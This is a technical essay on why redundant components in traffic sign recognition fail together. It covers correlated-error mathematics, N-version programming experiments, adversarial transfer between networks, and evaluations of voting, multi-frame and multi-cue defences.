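P(both fail) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If the main classifier errs on 1 per cent of signs, a shape detector errs on 20 per cent, and the correlation between their errors is ρ = 0.2, both fail on 0.996 per cent of signs. The detector therefore fails almost every time the classifier does, which makes it nearly worthless as a check, although two components with equal error rates would still be partly useful to each other at the same ρ. Designers need to measure how often the detector is right when the classifier is wrong, because this cannot be calculated from ρ alone. They have to measure it on real systems, since separate programs can share many errors.

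### Failures with a shared cause

Safety engineers approach the same problem by looking for the event that caused the joint failure. In *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, Rausand and Lundteigen define a common-cause failure as several failures that result from one shared cause, and stress that it can defeat redundancy. The nuclear industry led this work, and the first guideline on modelling such failures appeared in 1975 in an American reactor safety study. If a car has only one camera, mud on it is a common cause of failure for every cue taken from its image.

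The most widely used model is the beta-factor model. It assigns a fraction β of each component's failures to events that disable all the components at once. The remaining fraction, 1 − β, consists of failures that strike each component independently. For a majority of three and small p,

majority error ≈ βp + 3((1 − β)p)²

Suppose three very reliable components each have p = 0.1 per cent and share a tenth of their failures, so β = 0.1. The shared term is 0.01 per cent and the independent term is about 0.0002 per cent, which gives a majority error of about 0.0102 per cent. With full independence the error would be 0.0003 per cent, so sharing a tenth of the failures makes the system wrong about 34 times as often. About 98 per cent of the remaining errors come from the shared cause. Adding a fourth or fifth component would not reduce those errors, because the shared event disables the new components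 too.

Shared failures increase the majority error by the largest factor when the individual components are most reliable. With p = 5% and the same β, the majority error rises only from 0.725% to about 1.1%, because independent double failures are already common. Lowering p reduces the independent term in proportion to p², but the shared term only in proportion to p.

Shared failures also make unanimous agreement less reliable than it seems. Three independent components with p = 0.1% would all be wrong about one sign in a billion. With β = 0.1, they are all wrong about one in 10,000, and the system gets no warning because they agree. Sasahara and colleagues likewise point out that a panel of AI models that is unanimously wrong looks exactly like one that is unanimously correct.

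Even a small shared fraction matters, and ordinary tests may not reveal it. At p = 0.1%, a β of only 1% makes the majority error about four times as high as under independence. That β would cause roughly one joint failure in every 100,000 images, so a test on all of GTSRB's roughly 50,000 images could easily find none.

The model is crude because it assumes that a shared cause always disables every component. If a cause disabled only two of three cues, it would defeat a majority vote but not a system that needed only one working cue, yet the basic model uses the same rate of shared failures for both designs. In *Use of the PDS method for railway applications*, the Norwegian research organisation SINTEF describes its refinement, which multiplies the term for shared failures by a factor that depends on the number of components and how many must work.

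### Uncorrelated is not the same as independent

For two yes/no failures, zero correlation is equivalent to independence. If ρ = 0, the formula gives a joint failure probability of p². By subtraction, each component fails alone with probability p(1 − p), and neither fails with probability (1 − p)². These are the products that independence requires.

With three components this no longer holds. Let one fair coin decide whether A fails and another whether B fails, and let C fail when exactly one of A and B does. The four outcomes are equally likely:

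| A | B | C | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| fails | fails | works | wrong |
| fails | works | fails | wrong |
| works | fails | fails | wrong |
| works | works | works | right |

Suppose components A and B fail independently, each half the time, and C fails when exactly one of them fails. C then also fails half the time, and each pair fails together a quarter of the time, so every pair is uncorrelated. But the three are not independent, because the failures of A and B determine whether C fails. A majority vote is wrong in 3/4 of cases, compared with 1/2 for three independent components. If C instead fails when A and B both fail or both work, every pair is still uncorrelated, but the majority is wrong in only 1/4 of cases.

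The example is extreme because the failures are so common. Counting the three pairs separately counts a triple failure three times, so

majority error = P(A and B fail) + P(A and C fail) + P(B and C fail) − 2 · P(all three fail)

If three components each misread 5 per cent of signs and the errors of every pair are uncorrelated, each pair fails together on 0.25 per cent of signs, which adds up to 0.75 per cent over the three pairs. The error rate of a majority vote must then lie between 0.25 and 0.75 per cent, depending on how often all three fail together. When failures are rare, a designer who has established that the pairs are uncorrelated therefore has a useful limit on the error of the vote. That limit is almost worthless under an attack that makes components fail half the time or more.

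Positive correlation widens the range. Kaniovski notes that for three or more voters, the individual accuracies and pairwise correlations are usually consistent with infinitely many patterns of joint failure. The table applies this to components that each get 5 per cent of signs wrong, with ρ = 0.2 for every pair.

| Pattern of joint failures | All three wrong | Majority wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Two never fail without the third | 1.2% | 1.2% |
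| Karge's opinion-leader model | 0.54% | 2.5% |
| No dependence beyond the pairs (Kaniovski's first theorem) | 0.16% | 3.3% |
| All three never fail together | 0% | 3.6% |

In each case the vote beats a single component, by a factor that ranges from about four to less than one and a half. Majority error is lowest here when all three components fail together, because two errors are enough to lose the vote and a third on the same sign doesn't change the result. But that pattern is the worst of the four for a system that relies on disagreement as a warning.

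Components that tend to fail on different signs can be even more reliable together than independent ones. In *Is Independence Good For Combining Classifiers?*, Kuncheva, Whitaker and colleagues listed all 28 ways in which three classifiers can each get six out of ten objects right. The accuracy of the majority vote ranged from 40 to 90 per cent, compared with 64.8 per cent for independent classifiers. In the best case, all three were wrong about one object, and exactly one was wrong about each of the other nine. In the worst case, all three were right about the same four objects, and only one was right about each of the other six. The majority vote was more accurate than that of independent classifiers in 12 of the 28 cases and less accurate than a single classifier in five. Kuncheva and colleagues add that nobody knows which of the cases is most likely in practice.

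If three cues each fail on 5 per cent of signs but no two fail on the same sign, the majority is never wrong. Designers who look for cues with different failure modes are therefore aiming for something better than independence, since independent cues sometimes fail together. This pattern is at least plausible for some causes of failure, such as a branch that hides only a sign's outline or stickers that cover only its letters. Mud and darkness, however, tend to make cues fail together.

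### Weighing evidence instead of counting votes

A majority vote treats every component alike. A better rule asks how much each report should change the odds. The likelihood ratio of a report is the probability of getting it if the sign is a stop sign, divided by the probability of getting it if the sign is something else. A ratio of 1 means that the report is useless, a higher ratio favours "stop", and a ratio below 1 counts against it. If the reports are independent once the true sign is given, Bayes' rule takes the form

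odds after the reports = odds before × ratio 1 × ratio 2 × …

Suppose a sign is equally likely to be a stop sign or a speed limit 45 sign. Stickers have fooled the main classifier, as in the RP2 attack, but the auxiliary detectors still respond to the real sign. All numbers in this example are invented.

| Report | Probability if stop sign | Probability if speed limit sign | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
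| Octagon seen | 95% | 5% | 19 |
| Red seen | 80% | 20% | 4 |
| Word STOP read | 90% | 3% | 30 |
| Main classifier gives "speed limit 45" | 1.9% | 95% | 1/50 |

The product is 19 × 4 × 30 ÷ 50 = 45.6. Odds of 45.6 to 1 give a probability of 45.6/46.6, or about 98 per cent, that the sign is a stop sign. The main classifier's output alone would have given 2 per cent.

The ratio for the main classifier has to come from its measured errors. If a designer instead treated a softmax output of 0.999 as the true probability, the ratio would be 1/999 and the result would drop to about 70 per cent. An overconfident network can thus cancel much of the evidence from the other cues.

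Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, with one positive or negative term per report. A majority vote is the special case in which all terms have the same size. *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (2020) proves that for independent, equally accurate classifiers and even prior odds, the majority decision has the lowest possible error. Kuncheva and Rodríguez (2012), in *A weighted voting framework for classifiers ensembles*, derive the weighted vote and the multiplication of likelihoods from the same basis, with weaker assumptions about the individual accuracies. The classifier that errs on 1 per cent of signs has a ratio of 99, and the two detectors that each err on 20 per cent have a combined ratio of 4 × 4 = 16, so the classifier outweighs both detectors even when they disagree with it.

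When all components are equally accurate, the margin of the vote alone determines how likely the majority is to be right. In an example from Sasahara and colleagues, 14 advisers are each right 70 per cent of the time. Their majority is right in 93.8 per cent of cases overall, but after a split of 8 to 6 the probability is only 84.5 per cent. Two advisers who agree would give the same probability, because the other twelve votes split evenly and cancel out.

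These calculations assume that the cues are conditionally independent given the true sign. Octagons and red can go together across all signs, because stop signs have both, without violating this assumption. It fails if a missed octagon makes a missed colour more likely among stop signs, or if a false octagon makes a false report of red more likely among speed limit signs. For example, if the software finds the octagon by first isolating a red area, it can never report an octagon without red. The report of red then adds no information, and the correct product is 19 × 30 ÷ 50 = 11.4, or a 92 per cent probability of a stop sign. The three cues need a combined ratio above 50 to outweigh the classifier. Their ratio is 2,280 if they are independent, but if they largely repeat one another, it could be below 50 and the right answer would be "speed limit".

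### Independence for which inputs?

Whether two components fail independently depends on the inputs they are tested on, so a claim of independence should name those inputs. Suppose two detectors each err on 1 per cent of signs by day and 20 per cent at night, and their errors are independent within each period. A test on daytime images alone would find no correlation. If half the images were taken at night, each detector would err on 10.5 per cent of them overall, and independent errors would coincide on 1.1 per cent. The detectors would actually fail together on 2.0 per cent, a correlation of about 0.1.

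The likelihood ratios also depend on the mix of conditions. A ratio of 19 for the octagon may hold for clean signs in sunshine but fall close to 1 in a snowstorm, when the detector misses most octagons and produces more false ones. A system that keeps multiplying by 19 in the snow will compute too high a probability for its answer, even if its cues remain independent.

Tests with random dirt, blur and glare can show how often components fail together under that mix of conditions. An attacker chooses inputs outside that mix, so components that never failed together in the tests may still fail together every time a car passes an altered sign.

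## Why redundant networks and repeated frames fail together

The easiest way to add components to a sign reader is to use more of what it already has: a second and third neural network, several frames instead of one, or another camera of the same kind. These components depend on the same training pictures or the same sign, so they are unlikely to fail independently. Software engineers ran into this problem in the 1980s, when they had several people write the same program in the hope that no two would make the same mistake.

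### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In N-version programming, separate teams write N programs from one specification, and the programs vote on every output. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) dates the proposal to 1978 and explains the reasoning: different teams will make different coding mistakes, so if one of three programs is wrong, the other two outvote it. N versions cost about N times as much as one, so the method was mostly limited to safety-critical systems. Language models have made programs cheap to write, and people are experimenting with the method again.

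Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version ran on one million test inputs. The average failure rate was about 0.07 per cent, and six versions never failed. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with the roughly 130 expected if versions with those individual failure rates had failed independently. Eight versions failed together on two of the inputs.

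Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis that the versions failed independently at the 99 per cent confidence level, though only for the problem they had set. Ganssle, an engineer who writes about embedded software, stresses that they attached many caveats. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment. Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that these critics had described their work inaccurately. In *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (1990), Brilliant, Knight and Leveson traced the failures to faults in the code and concluded that minor changes in working conditions, such as using a different programming language for each version, would do little to prevent joint failures.

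Redundancy has worked better in hardware, where identical parts wear out at different times. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* cautions that the same does not necessarily hold for software. A design fault is present from the start and causes a failure whenever an input triggers it, so two programs with faults triggered by the same input will fail at the same moment. A trained neural network is similar, since it gives the same wrong answer every time it receives the same image.

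Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence for very reliable systems, and that the other arguments for this assumption are too weak to make it an axiom.

### Some inputs are hard for everyone

Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee published a model in 1985 that explains how programs can fail together even when their authors never communicate. For each input x, let θ(x) be the probability that a version picked at random from all those that might have been written fails on x. Two versions written separately fail independently on any given input, so both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

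P(one version fails) = average of θ(x) = p

P(both fail) = average of θ(x)² = p² + variance of θ(x)

A variance is never negative, so joint failures are at least as common as they would be if failures were independent. The two rates are equal only if every input is equally hard.

Suppose that neural networks misread 1 per cent of ordinary sign images, which make up 90 per cent of the total, and 41 per cent of the remaining images, which are dark, blurred or partly covered. The average error is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 41 = 5 per cent. Two networks both fail on 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.41² = 1.7 per cent of images, nearly seven times the 0.25 per cent expected under independence. Voting suffers accordingly:

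| Event | Independent errors | Errors concentrated on hard images |
|---|---|---|
| One network wrong | 5% | 5% |
| Two networks both wrong | 0.25% | 1.7% |
| Majority of three wrong | 0.725% | 3.7% |
| Majority of five wrong | 0.116% | 3.3% |

Adding networks still helps here, though slowly, because each network reads even a hard image correctly more often than not. An attacker, however, searches for an x with the highest possible θ(x) instead of picking images at random. Once θ(x) exceeds one half, adding networks makes an error more likely.

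Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model in 1989 to versions built by different methods, each with its own pattern of difficulty. The variance is then replaced by a covariance, which can be negative:

P(A and B both fail) = p_A · p_B + covariance of θ_A(x) and θ_B(x)

If method A does poorly on one tenth of the images and method B on a different tenth, at the same error rates as before, both fail on only 0.09 per cent of images. This is lower than if their errors were independent, but it requires methods that do poorly on different images. There is little reason to expect that of a second network trained on the same pictures.

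Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, ask whether alignment techniques, which are meant to keep AI systems from causing harm, also fail together. They compare seven techniques across seven failure modes, by argument rather than experiment, and tentatively conclude that the techniques share many failure modes, though with notable differences.

### Why an attack carries over to another network

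An adversarial example computed on one network often misleads another, a property called transfer. Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2013 that this happened even when the networks were trained on separate sets of images. The posters and stickers that Eykholt's group computed on YOLO v2 hid a stop sign from Faster R-CNN in anywhere from 19 to 86 per cent of frames.

Part of the explanation lies in the gradients that attackers use. If an attacker computes a small change δ on network A, its effect on the loss of network B is approximately

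change in B's loss ≈ δ · ∇ₓL_B

The dot product multiplies the change at each pixel by B's sensitivity to that pixel and adds up the results. When the two networks have similar gradients, a change that raises A's loss also raises B's. If the gradients were at right angles, the change would typically affect B about as little as random noise of the same size. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues suggested in 2014 that networks trained for the same task learn similar weights, which would give them similar gradients.

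Andrew Ilyas and colleagues offered a reason for the similarity in 2019. They altered photographs slightly so that a network assigned each one to a wrong class, then labelled each photograph with that wrong class. The labels looked wrong to people, yet a new network trained only on these photographs classified unaltered ones far better than chance. The alterations must therefore have contained patterns that correlate with the classes but that people do not notice. Networks trained on similar images can learn to rely on the same patterns, so an attacker who changes those patterns can mislead several networks at once.

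Researchers have tried to train the networks in a group to have different weaknesses. Tianyu Pang and colleagues (2019) trained networks to differ in their predictions for the less likely classes while still agreeing on the right one. Sanjay Kariyappa and Moinuddin Qureshi (2019) penalised networks whose gradients pointed in similar directions, and Huanrui Yang and colleagues (2020) trained each network to resist patterns that misled the others. With such training, attacks made for one network worked less often on the others, and the group was more accurate on attacks computed on networks outside it. The training gave less protection when the attacker could use the group's own gradients, and Florian Tramèr and colleagues circumvented Pang's method in 2020. These studies used general-purpose datasets of small images, so they don't show how much diversity the same training would produce in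 sign classifiers.

### Three networks vote on German signs

In 2025, Gao and colleagues tested voting among AlexNet, VGG16 and EfficientNetB0, three networks of different design and age. They trained each network separately on the same GTSRB images. They then used half of the 12,630 test images to set the voting weights and the other half to measure the results.

Gao and colleagues compared several voting rules. In majority voting, the system uses AlexNet's answer if all three networks disagree. Soft voting adds up the networks' probabilities for each sign and picks the sign with the highest total. The safety-weighted versions give less influence to networks that make dangerous mistakes. A minor error scores 1 and a severe one scores 10, and each network's weight is inversely proportional to its average score.

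The attacks were digital. The table shows accuracy on clean images and robust accuracy, which is the share of images still classified correctly after an attack at the smaller of the two strengths tested (ε = 0.03). PGD is projected gradient descent, run here for ten steps, and FGSM is a related single-step attack.

| System | Clean | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 94.28% | 92.95% | 46.90% |
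| VGG16 | 97.34% | 96.50% | 56.77% |
| EfficientNetB0 | 98.16% | 97.32% | 55.47% |
| Majority vote | 97.89% | 97.66% | 61.74% |
| Safety-weighted vote | 98.16% | 97.82% | 60.74% |
| Soft vote | 98.34% | 98.07% | 61.85% |
| Safety-weighted soft vote | 98.35% | 98.15% | 62.20% |

The three networks did not err independently, even on clean images. If they had, at least two would have been wrong on about 19 of the 6,315 images in the evaluation half, or 0.30 per cent. The majority vote was wrong on 133 images, or 2.11 per cent, and it could be wrong only when at least two networks were. Joint failures were therefore at least seven times as common as expected under independence. The majority vote also did slightly worse than EfficientNetB0 alone.

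Under PGD, the best vote misclassified more than a third of the signs. It was only 5.4 percentage points more accurate than VGG16, the most accurate single network under this attack, and 15 points more accurate than AlexNet, the comparison Gao and colleagues emphasise.

The weighting had a larger effect on which errors occurred. Under PGD, the majority vote made 338 severe errors and the safety-weighted soft vote made 48, although their accuracies differed by less than half a point. Many of the majority vote's severe errors probably came from falling back on AlexNet, the weakest of the three networks, since the unweighted soft vote made only 66.

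Gao and colleagues do not say which network the attacks were computed on, and this affects how far their results support voting. EfficientNetB0's published weight is 0.573, more than half of the total, so the safety-weighted vote always gives the same answer as that network. The two have identical accuracy on clean images. Under PGD, however, EfficientNetB0 scored 55.47 per cent alone and the vote scored 60.74 per cent, and at ε = 0.05 the gap grew to almost ten points. Unless the weights had changed, the vote must have been tested on different attacked images from those given to EfficientNetB0 alone.

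The most likely explanation is that the single-network scores come from attacks on each network in turn, while the votes were all tested on one set of images computed on AlexNet, whose score is the same in both comparisons. If so, an attack on AlexNet cut EfficientNetB0's accuracy from 98 to 61 per cent by transfer alone. The votes' robust accuracy would then apply only to an attacker who knew the weakest of the three networks and neither of the others.

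### What more frames can correct

Combining the frames that the camera takes anyway costs less than running more networks. Let the margin of a frame be the score for "stop" minus the highest score for any other sign, so that a negative margin means a wrong answer. Over k frames the average margin is

average margin = s + b + (n₁ + n₂ + … + nₖ) / k

Here, s is the contribution of the true sign, nᵢ is the noise in frame i, and b is the effect of a sticker. If the noise is independent from frame to frame, the standard deviation of its average over k frames shrinks in proportion to 1/√k. The sticker is in every frame, so averaging does not reduce b.

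Suppose s = 2, the noise has a standard deviation of 3, and the sticker shifts the margin by −3. For normally distributed noise, the errors are:

| Frames averaged | Clean sign misread | Sign with sticker misread |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 63% |
| 9 | 2.3% | 84% |
| 25 | 0.04% | 95% |

Averaging frames nearly eliminates errors on the clean sign, but it also makes the attack succeed more reliably, because noise no longer cancels the sticker's effect in some frames. Averaging helps less when noise persists across frames, as it might with a dirty lens. If the noise in any two frames has a correlation of 0.2, averaging 25 frames still leaves an error rate of about 8 per cent on the clean sign.

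The effect of real stickers varies from frame to frame. The detector version of RP2 rarely worked at close range, so a system that gave more weight to close frames would have identified the sign correctly. This would have helped less against the first RP2 stickers, which succeeded in most frames of the drive-by test. A majority vote over those frames would have given the wrong answer.

Experiments support using several frames to handle ordinary camera faults. In *Robust Traffic Sign Recognition Against Camera Failures*, Atif, Ceccarelli and colleagues (2022) simulated 13 faults, including blur, rain, ice, dirt, dead pixels and a broken lens. By varying the settings for each, they produced 103 altered copies of three collections of sign images. They compared classifiers given a single frame with classifiers given a sliding window of three. In the window system, one or more networks classified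 each frame separately, and a trained second-stage classifier combined all their probabilities.

On clean images, the best single network reached 99.35 per cent on GTSRB and 96.03 per cent on DITS, an Italian collection. The best systems with a window reached 100 per cent on both. Systems with a window also reached 100 per cent on the altered GTSRB images for six faults: blur, colour fringes, condensation, dead pixels, dirt and a failure in reconstructing colour. The task was easier than normal sign recognition because Atif and colleagues merged the sign types into at most nine broad categories.

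Windows brought no significant improvement against a broken lens, ice, noise or extreme brightness. When every frame is almost black or almost white, more frames add no information. Adding a second or third network to the window helped with some faults and hurt with others. Atif and colleagues suggest that this is because an additional network can also misread a frame that the first one read correctly.

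In the third collection, BelgiumTSC, each window consists of three pictures taken at the same moment by cameras in different positions, rather than successive frames. These windows also allowed 100 per cent accuracy on clean images, but on altered images they did so only when the fault was colour fringes.

The same group then tried to make each network more robust instead of giving it more frames. In *Tolerate Failures of the Visual Camera With Robust Image Classifiers* (2023), Atif, Ceccarelli and colleagues added images with the simulated faults to the training data. This improved accuracy on altered images and even on clean ones. Errors on clean images fell from 82 to 0 among 12,570 images in one collection and from 46 to 9 among 1,159 in another. The method requires engineers to know the faults in advance, and the study does not consider deliberate attacks.

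### Repairing a sign from several views

Several images of a sign can also be used to repair its appearance before a network classifies it. *Secure Traffic Sign Recognition* (Cao, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) describes SafeSign, a system meant to undo attacks with light, such as infrared spots, laser lines, shaped shadows and projected graffiti. SafeSign combines the images into one repaired image, which goes to the existing classifier. Its network includes an attention mechanism, which learns how much weight to give each image and colour channel.

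Cao and colleagues trained SafeSign on disturbances that a second network generated in varying parts of the sign, so it did not have to learn from the attacks it would later face. SafeSign raised accuracy on attacked signs from about 40 to 94.7 per cent, averaged over three recognition models. Without the attention mechanism, accuracy was 19.9 points lower. Accuracy levelled off at about 95 per cent once the system had six images.

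Cao and colleagues drew these images at random from pictures of the same type of sign, not from successive frames of one drive, so the disturbance could cover the digits in one image and the rim in another. SafeSign could then fill in each damaged part from an image where it was intact. When a car approaches a real sign, a patch of light that stays on the digits covers them in every frame, and the missing information may not be available in any of them. The 94.7 per cent is therefore likely to be too high for a moving car facing a steady light. It may be more accurate for light that flickers, moves or is visible from only one angle.

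### Two cameras with different fields of view

A second camera with a different lens gives the system another set of images of the same sign. *Sequence-Preserving Dual-FoV Defense for Traffic Sign and Light Recognition in Autonomous Vehicles* (Joshi, Koda and Phadke, 2025) combined a medium-range camera covering 50 degrees with a long-range camera covering 25 degrees. The researchers assembled 500 driving sequences containing signs or traffic lights and kept 100 of them, about 30,000 frames, for testing.

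Their system first simplifies the images by reducing the number of brightness levels or smoothing out isolated pixels. It then softens the networks' probabilities and computes the entropy of each camera's answer,

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + pₗ log pₗ)

which is low when one sign has nearly all the probability. The system adopts the answer with the lower entropy and finally takes a vote over five to seven frames, giving more weight to sharp, unobstructed ones.

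Joshi and colleagues report that the share of disturbed inputs the system misread fell from 37.4 to 18.2 per cent. They call this the attack success rate, but the disturbances included rain, glare and dirt as well as computed patterns. Voting over frames brought the largest single reduction, from 23.6 to 18.2 per cent. The second camera's contribution is harder to judge. Checking one camera against the other added 1.7 points to the detection score in the step-by-step comparison, yet the paper also reports a loss of 18.3 per cent when only one camera is available.

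Choosing the more certain camera makes sense when glare blinds one of them, because the blinded camera's answer will usually be uncertain. It is risky against a sticker, because an attack can make a network very confident in a wrong answer, as the RP2 stickers did with the GTSRB classifier. If the pattern works only at the resolution of the long-range camera, the system may discard the correct but less certain answer from the other camera. The short vote offers little protection, because seven frames cover less than a quarter of a second. The paper reports that the average disturbance lasted 2.8 seconds and recommends a voting window longer than that.

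When Joshi and colleagues directed attacks at the defence, the attacks' success rate rose from 18.2 to 26.4 per cent. They tested only 15 disturbances physically, by photographing them again, and acknowledge that this is too few for statistical conclusions.

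## Shape, colour, symbol and text as separate cues

A second neural network trained on the same pictures tends to fail where the first one does, but a detector that looks only for an octagon, or only for red, uses so much less of the image that it may well fail on different signs. Such an auxiliary detector is a simple model that reports one cue, while other components identify the sign. *Accelerating Road Sign Ground Truth Construction with Knowledge Graph and Machine Learning* (2020) sets out a formal vocabulary for describing signs by the same four cues: shape, colour, text and printed icons. It distinguishes the shape of the plate from shapes printed on it. The two are easy to confuse in a camera image, because an octagon printed on a white board has the same outline as a real stop sign.

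### Colour

Software usually extracts colour with a mask, which keeps the pixels of one colour and discards the rest. A camera records each pixel as amounts of red, green and blue (R, G and B), each from 0 to 255. The software converts these into a hue, which is an angle on the colour wheel with red at 0°, and a saturation, which is 0 for grey and 1 for a pure colour. If M is the largest of the three values and m the smallest, then

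saturation = (M − m) / M

hue = 60° · (G − B) / (M − m), when red is the largest value

A mask for red might keep pixels with a hue within 15° of red and a saturation above 0.5. The detector reports "red" if enough pixels in the crop pass. The values below are invented to illustrate how fading and coloured light affect this test.

| Pixel | R, G, B | Hue | Saturation | Passes as red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
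| Red paint in daylight | 180, 30, 40 | 356° | 0.83 | Yes |
| The same paint in half the light | 90, 15, 20 | 356° | 0.83 | Yes |
| The same paint, faded halfway to light grey | 190, 115, 120 | 356° | 0.39 | No |
| White paint under an orange street lamp | 200, 120, 40 | 30° | 0.80 | No, but no longer white |

Dimmer light alone does not change hue or saturation, because it shrinks the red, green and blue values in proportion. Fading leaves the hue unchanged but lowers the saturation, so the detector misses an old sign that a driver would still call red. A lower saturation threshold would catch it but would also produce more false reports from brick walls and rusty metal. In near darkness the three values are so small that electronic noise can shift the hue to almost any value.

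Even a perfect colour detector can only sort signs into groups. In Europe, most prohibition and warning signs have a red border, so colour alone does not distinguish a speed limit from a ban on overtaking. Many other roadside objects are also red.

### Shape

To find a shape, the software first marks edges, the places where brightness changes sharply. It joins them into closed outlines and replaces each outline with the simplest polygon that stays within a set distance of it. A polygon with eight corners and roughly equal angles counts as an octagon. For circles, a common method takes each edge point and records the centres of all circles that could pass through it. A real circle produces a centre that is recorded for many edge points.

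An octagon is nearly round, which limits how far away the software can recognise it. Between two corners, the side of a regular octagon lies inside the surrounding circle by at most

gap = r · (1 − cos 22.5°) ≈ 0.076 · r

where r is the circle's radius. On a sign 20 pixels across, r is 10 and the gap is about three quarters of a pixel, so the octagon and the circle are practically the same figure. At 60 pixels across, the gap is 2.3 pixels and the corners are visible.

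A branch or snow across the edge of a sign disrupts shape detection more than the same obstruction in the middle, because the polygon loses corners or gains false ones. An oblique view narrows the outline in proportion to the cosine of the angle. At 60 degrees, a circular sign appears as an ellipse half as wide as it is high, and some corners of an octagon merge. The detector also needs contrast between the sign and its background, which a dark red sign in front of dark trees may not provide.

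Shape identifies an American stop sign but very few others. Dozens of European prohibition signs are round, and rectangular signs share their shape with windows, advertisements and lorry doors. A stop sign is also octagonal from behind, although it then applies to traffic coming the other way.

### Symbols

A pictogram classifier is a neural network that distinguishes the drawings on signs, such as a lorry, a bicycle or two children. When signs share a shape and a colour, the drawing often determines their exact meaning. The drawings also differ between neighbouring countries, and road authorities redraw them from time to time.

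Maletzky, Thumfart and Wruß (2021), in *Comparing the Machine Readability of Traffic Sign Pictograms in Austria and Germany*, measured how much these differences affect machine recognition. They compared 24 types of sign (18 prohibitions and six warnings) in three designs: the current Austrian one, a proposed new Austrian one and the current German one. Four of the types had no German version, so they assembled or borrowed drawings for those. They inserted the pictograms into 14 photographed signs, added a disturbance such as noise, blur or rain, and lowered the resolution in five steps to simulate distance. Corresponding images in the three sets differed only in the pictogram, and even the pattern of the raindrops was the same. The experiment used 756,000 images and 108 trained networks.

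One of the two network designs had already done particularly well on traffic signs. The table gives its accuracy after training on all resolution levels, averaged over three repetitions.

| Trained on | Tested on current Austrian | Tested on proposed Austrian | Tested on German |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current Austrian | 98.89% | 80.18% | 83.94% |
| Proposed Austrian | not tested | 98.68% | 75.33% |
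| German | 82.03% | 77.35% | 98.85% |

Networks recognised all three designs equally well when trained on them. Accuracy fell by 15 to 23 percentage points on an unfamiliar design, although a person who knows one design would understand the others at once. A few signs accounted for most of the loss. Networks trained on German signs recognised only 1.13 per cent of the current Austrian signs for lorries with trailers, and often mistook them for the plain lorry sign. A second classifier trained on the same German pictures would probably make the same error.

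Low resolution reduced accuracy less. When Maletzky and colleagues trained and tested separate networks at each level of resolution, accuracy on the familiar design fell from about 99.6 per cent at the highest to just under 95 per cent at the lowest.

They also traced which pixels contributed to each answer. The networks relied mainly on the symbol and little on the sign's outline, which is unsurprising because the 24 types share only two outlines. The outline became important where a prohibition and a warning had similar symbols, as with the two bicycle signs. A network meant to report the symbol alone may therefore also use the border, unless the software removes it first. The networks also used only part of some symbols. For the Austrian sign against wrong-way driving, they used the two cars at the bottom but not the third car or most of the arrow. A patch over those two cars might therefore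 fool the networks, while a driver could still guess the meaning.

The images were synthetic and deliberately difficult, and most carmakers train on signs from several countries, so the size of the drop may not be the same in a production car. However, fine distinctions between signs remain hard for newer models. *Mapillary Vistas Validation for Fine-Grained Traffic Signs* (Garg and Aich, 2025) reports significant limitations in vision-language models, large networks that take images and text as input and answer in text.

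### Text

Optical character recognition turns a picture of writing into a string of characters. The software locates the lines of text, straightens them and passes them to a network that outputs one character after another. A text detector for signs then compares the string with a list of expected words. If the string is "STQP", one letter away from "STOP" and far from every other word on the list, the detector can correct the mistake.

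Misread numbers cannot be corrected this way. A 6 misread as an 8 turns a limit of 60 into 80, which is also a valid limit. A number can also stand for several things. The vocabulary in *Accelerating Road Sign Ground Truth Construction with Knowledge Graph and Machine Learning* sorts text on signs into speed, height, weight, time, names and other numbers. A text reader that finds "30" therefore needs another cue, usually the sign's shape, colour or other words, to identify it as a speed limit.

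Text is the most specific of the four cues and one of the most fragile. Blur of two or three pixels can close the gaps in an 8 or a 6 while leaving the sign's outline easy to find. Text also varies by language, so a text recogniser whose word list contains only "STOP" will not match "ARRÊT" on stop signs in Quebec or "ALTO" on those in Mexico, although the red octagon is the same.

### Disturbances that remove one cue and disturbances that remove all

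*Robustness testing of AI systems* (2021) lists rotated, covered and damaged signs, soiled or worn sensors and changing light among the conditions that a sign classifier has to withstand. The table gives judgements of how such disturbances affect each of the four cues, based on how the software extracts the cue, not on measurements. Published tests mostly concern whole systems. For instance, *Challenging Environments for Traffic Sign Detection* (2019) analyses detectors by disturbance type, severity and sign size, without separating the cues.

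| Disturbance | Colour | Shape | Symbol | Text | Shared cause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faded paint | Lost | Intact | Weaker | Weaker | Partly |
| Coloured light | Misleading | Intact | Intact | Intact | No |
| Branch or snow over the edge | Mostly intact | Lost | Mostly intact | Mostly intact | No |
| Dirt or sticker in the middle | Partly covered | Intact | Lost | Lost | Symbol and text |
| Oblique view | Intact | Distorted | Narrowed | Narrowed | All but colour |
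| Motion blur | Mostly intact | Weaker | Weaker | Lost | All but colour |
| Foreign design or language | Sometimes different | Usually the same | Often misread | Not matched | Symbol and text |
| Distance | Mostly intact | Octagon looks round | Lost | Lost | All but colour |
| Darkness | Lost | Lost | Lost | Lost | All four |
| Glare or mud on the lens | Lost | Lost | Lost | Lost | All four |
| Failed crop | Lost or taken from the wrong object | Lost | Lost | Lost | All four |

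The upper rows support treating the cues as separate. Coloured light and a branch over the sign's edge mostly affect different detectors. In the lower rows, the cues fail together more often. Headlights reduce the effect of darkness because signs reflect light back towards the car, but only if the car is facing the sign.

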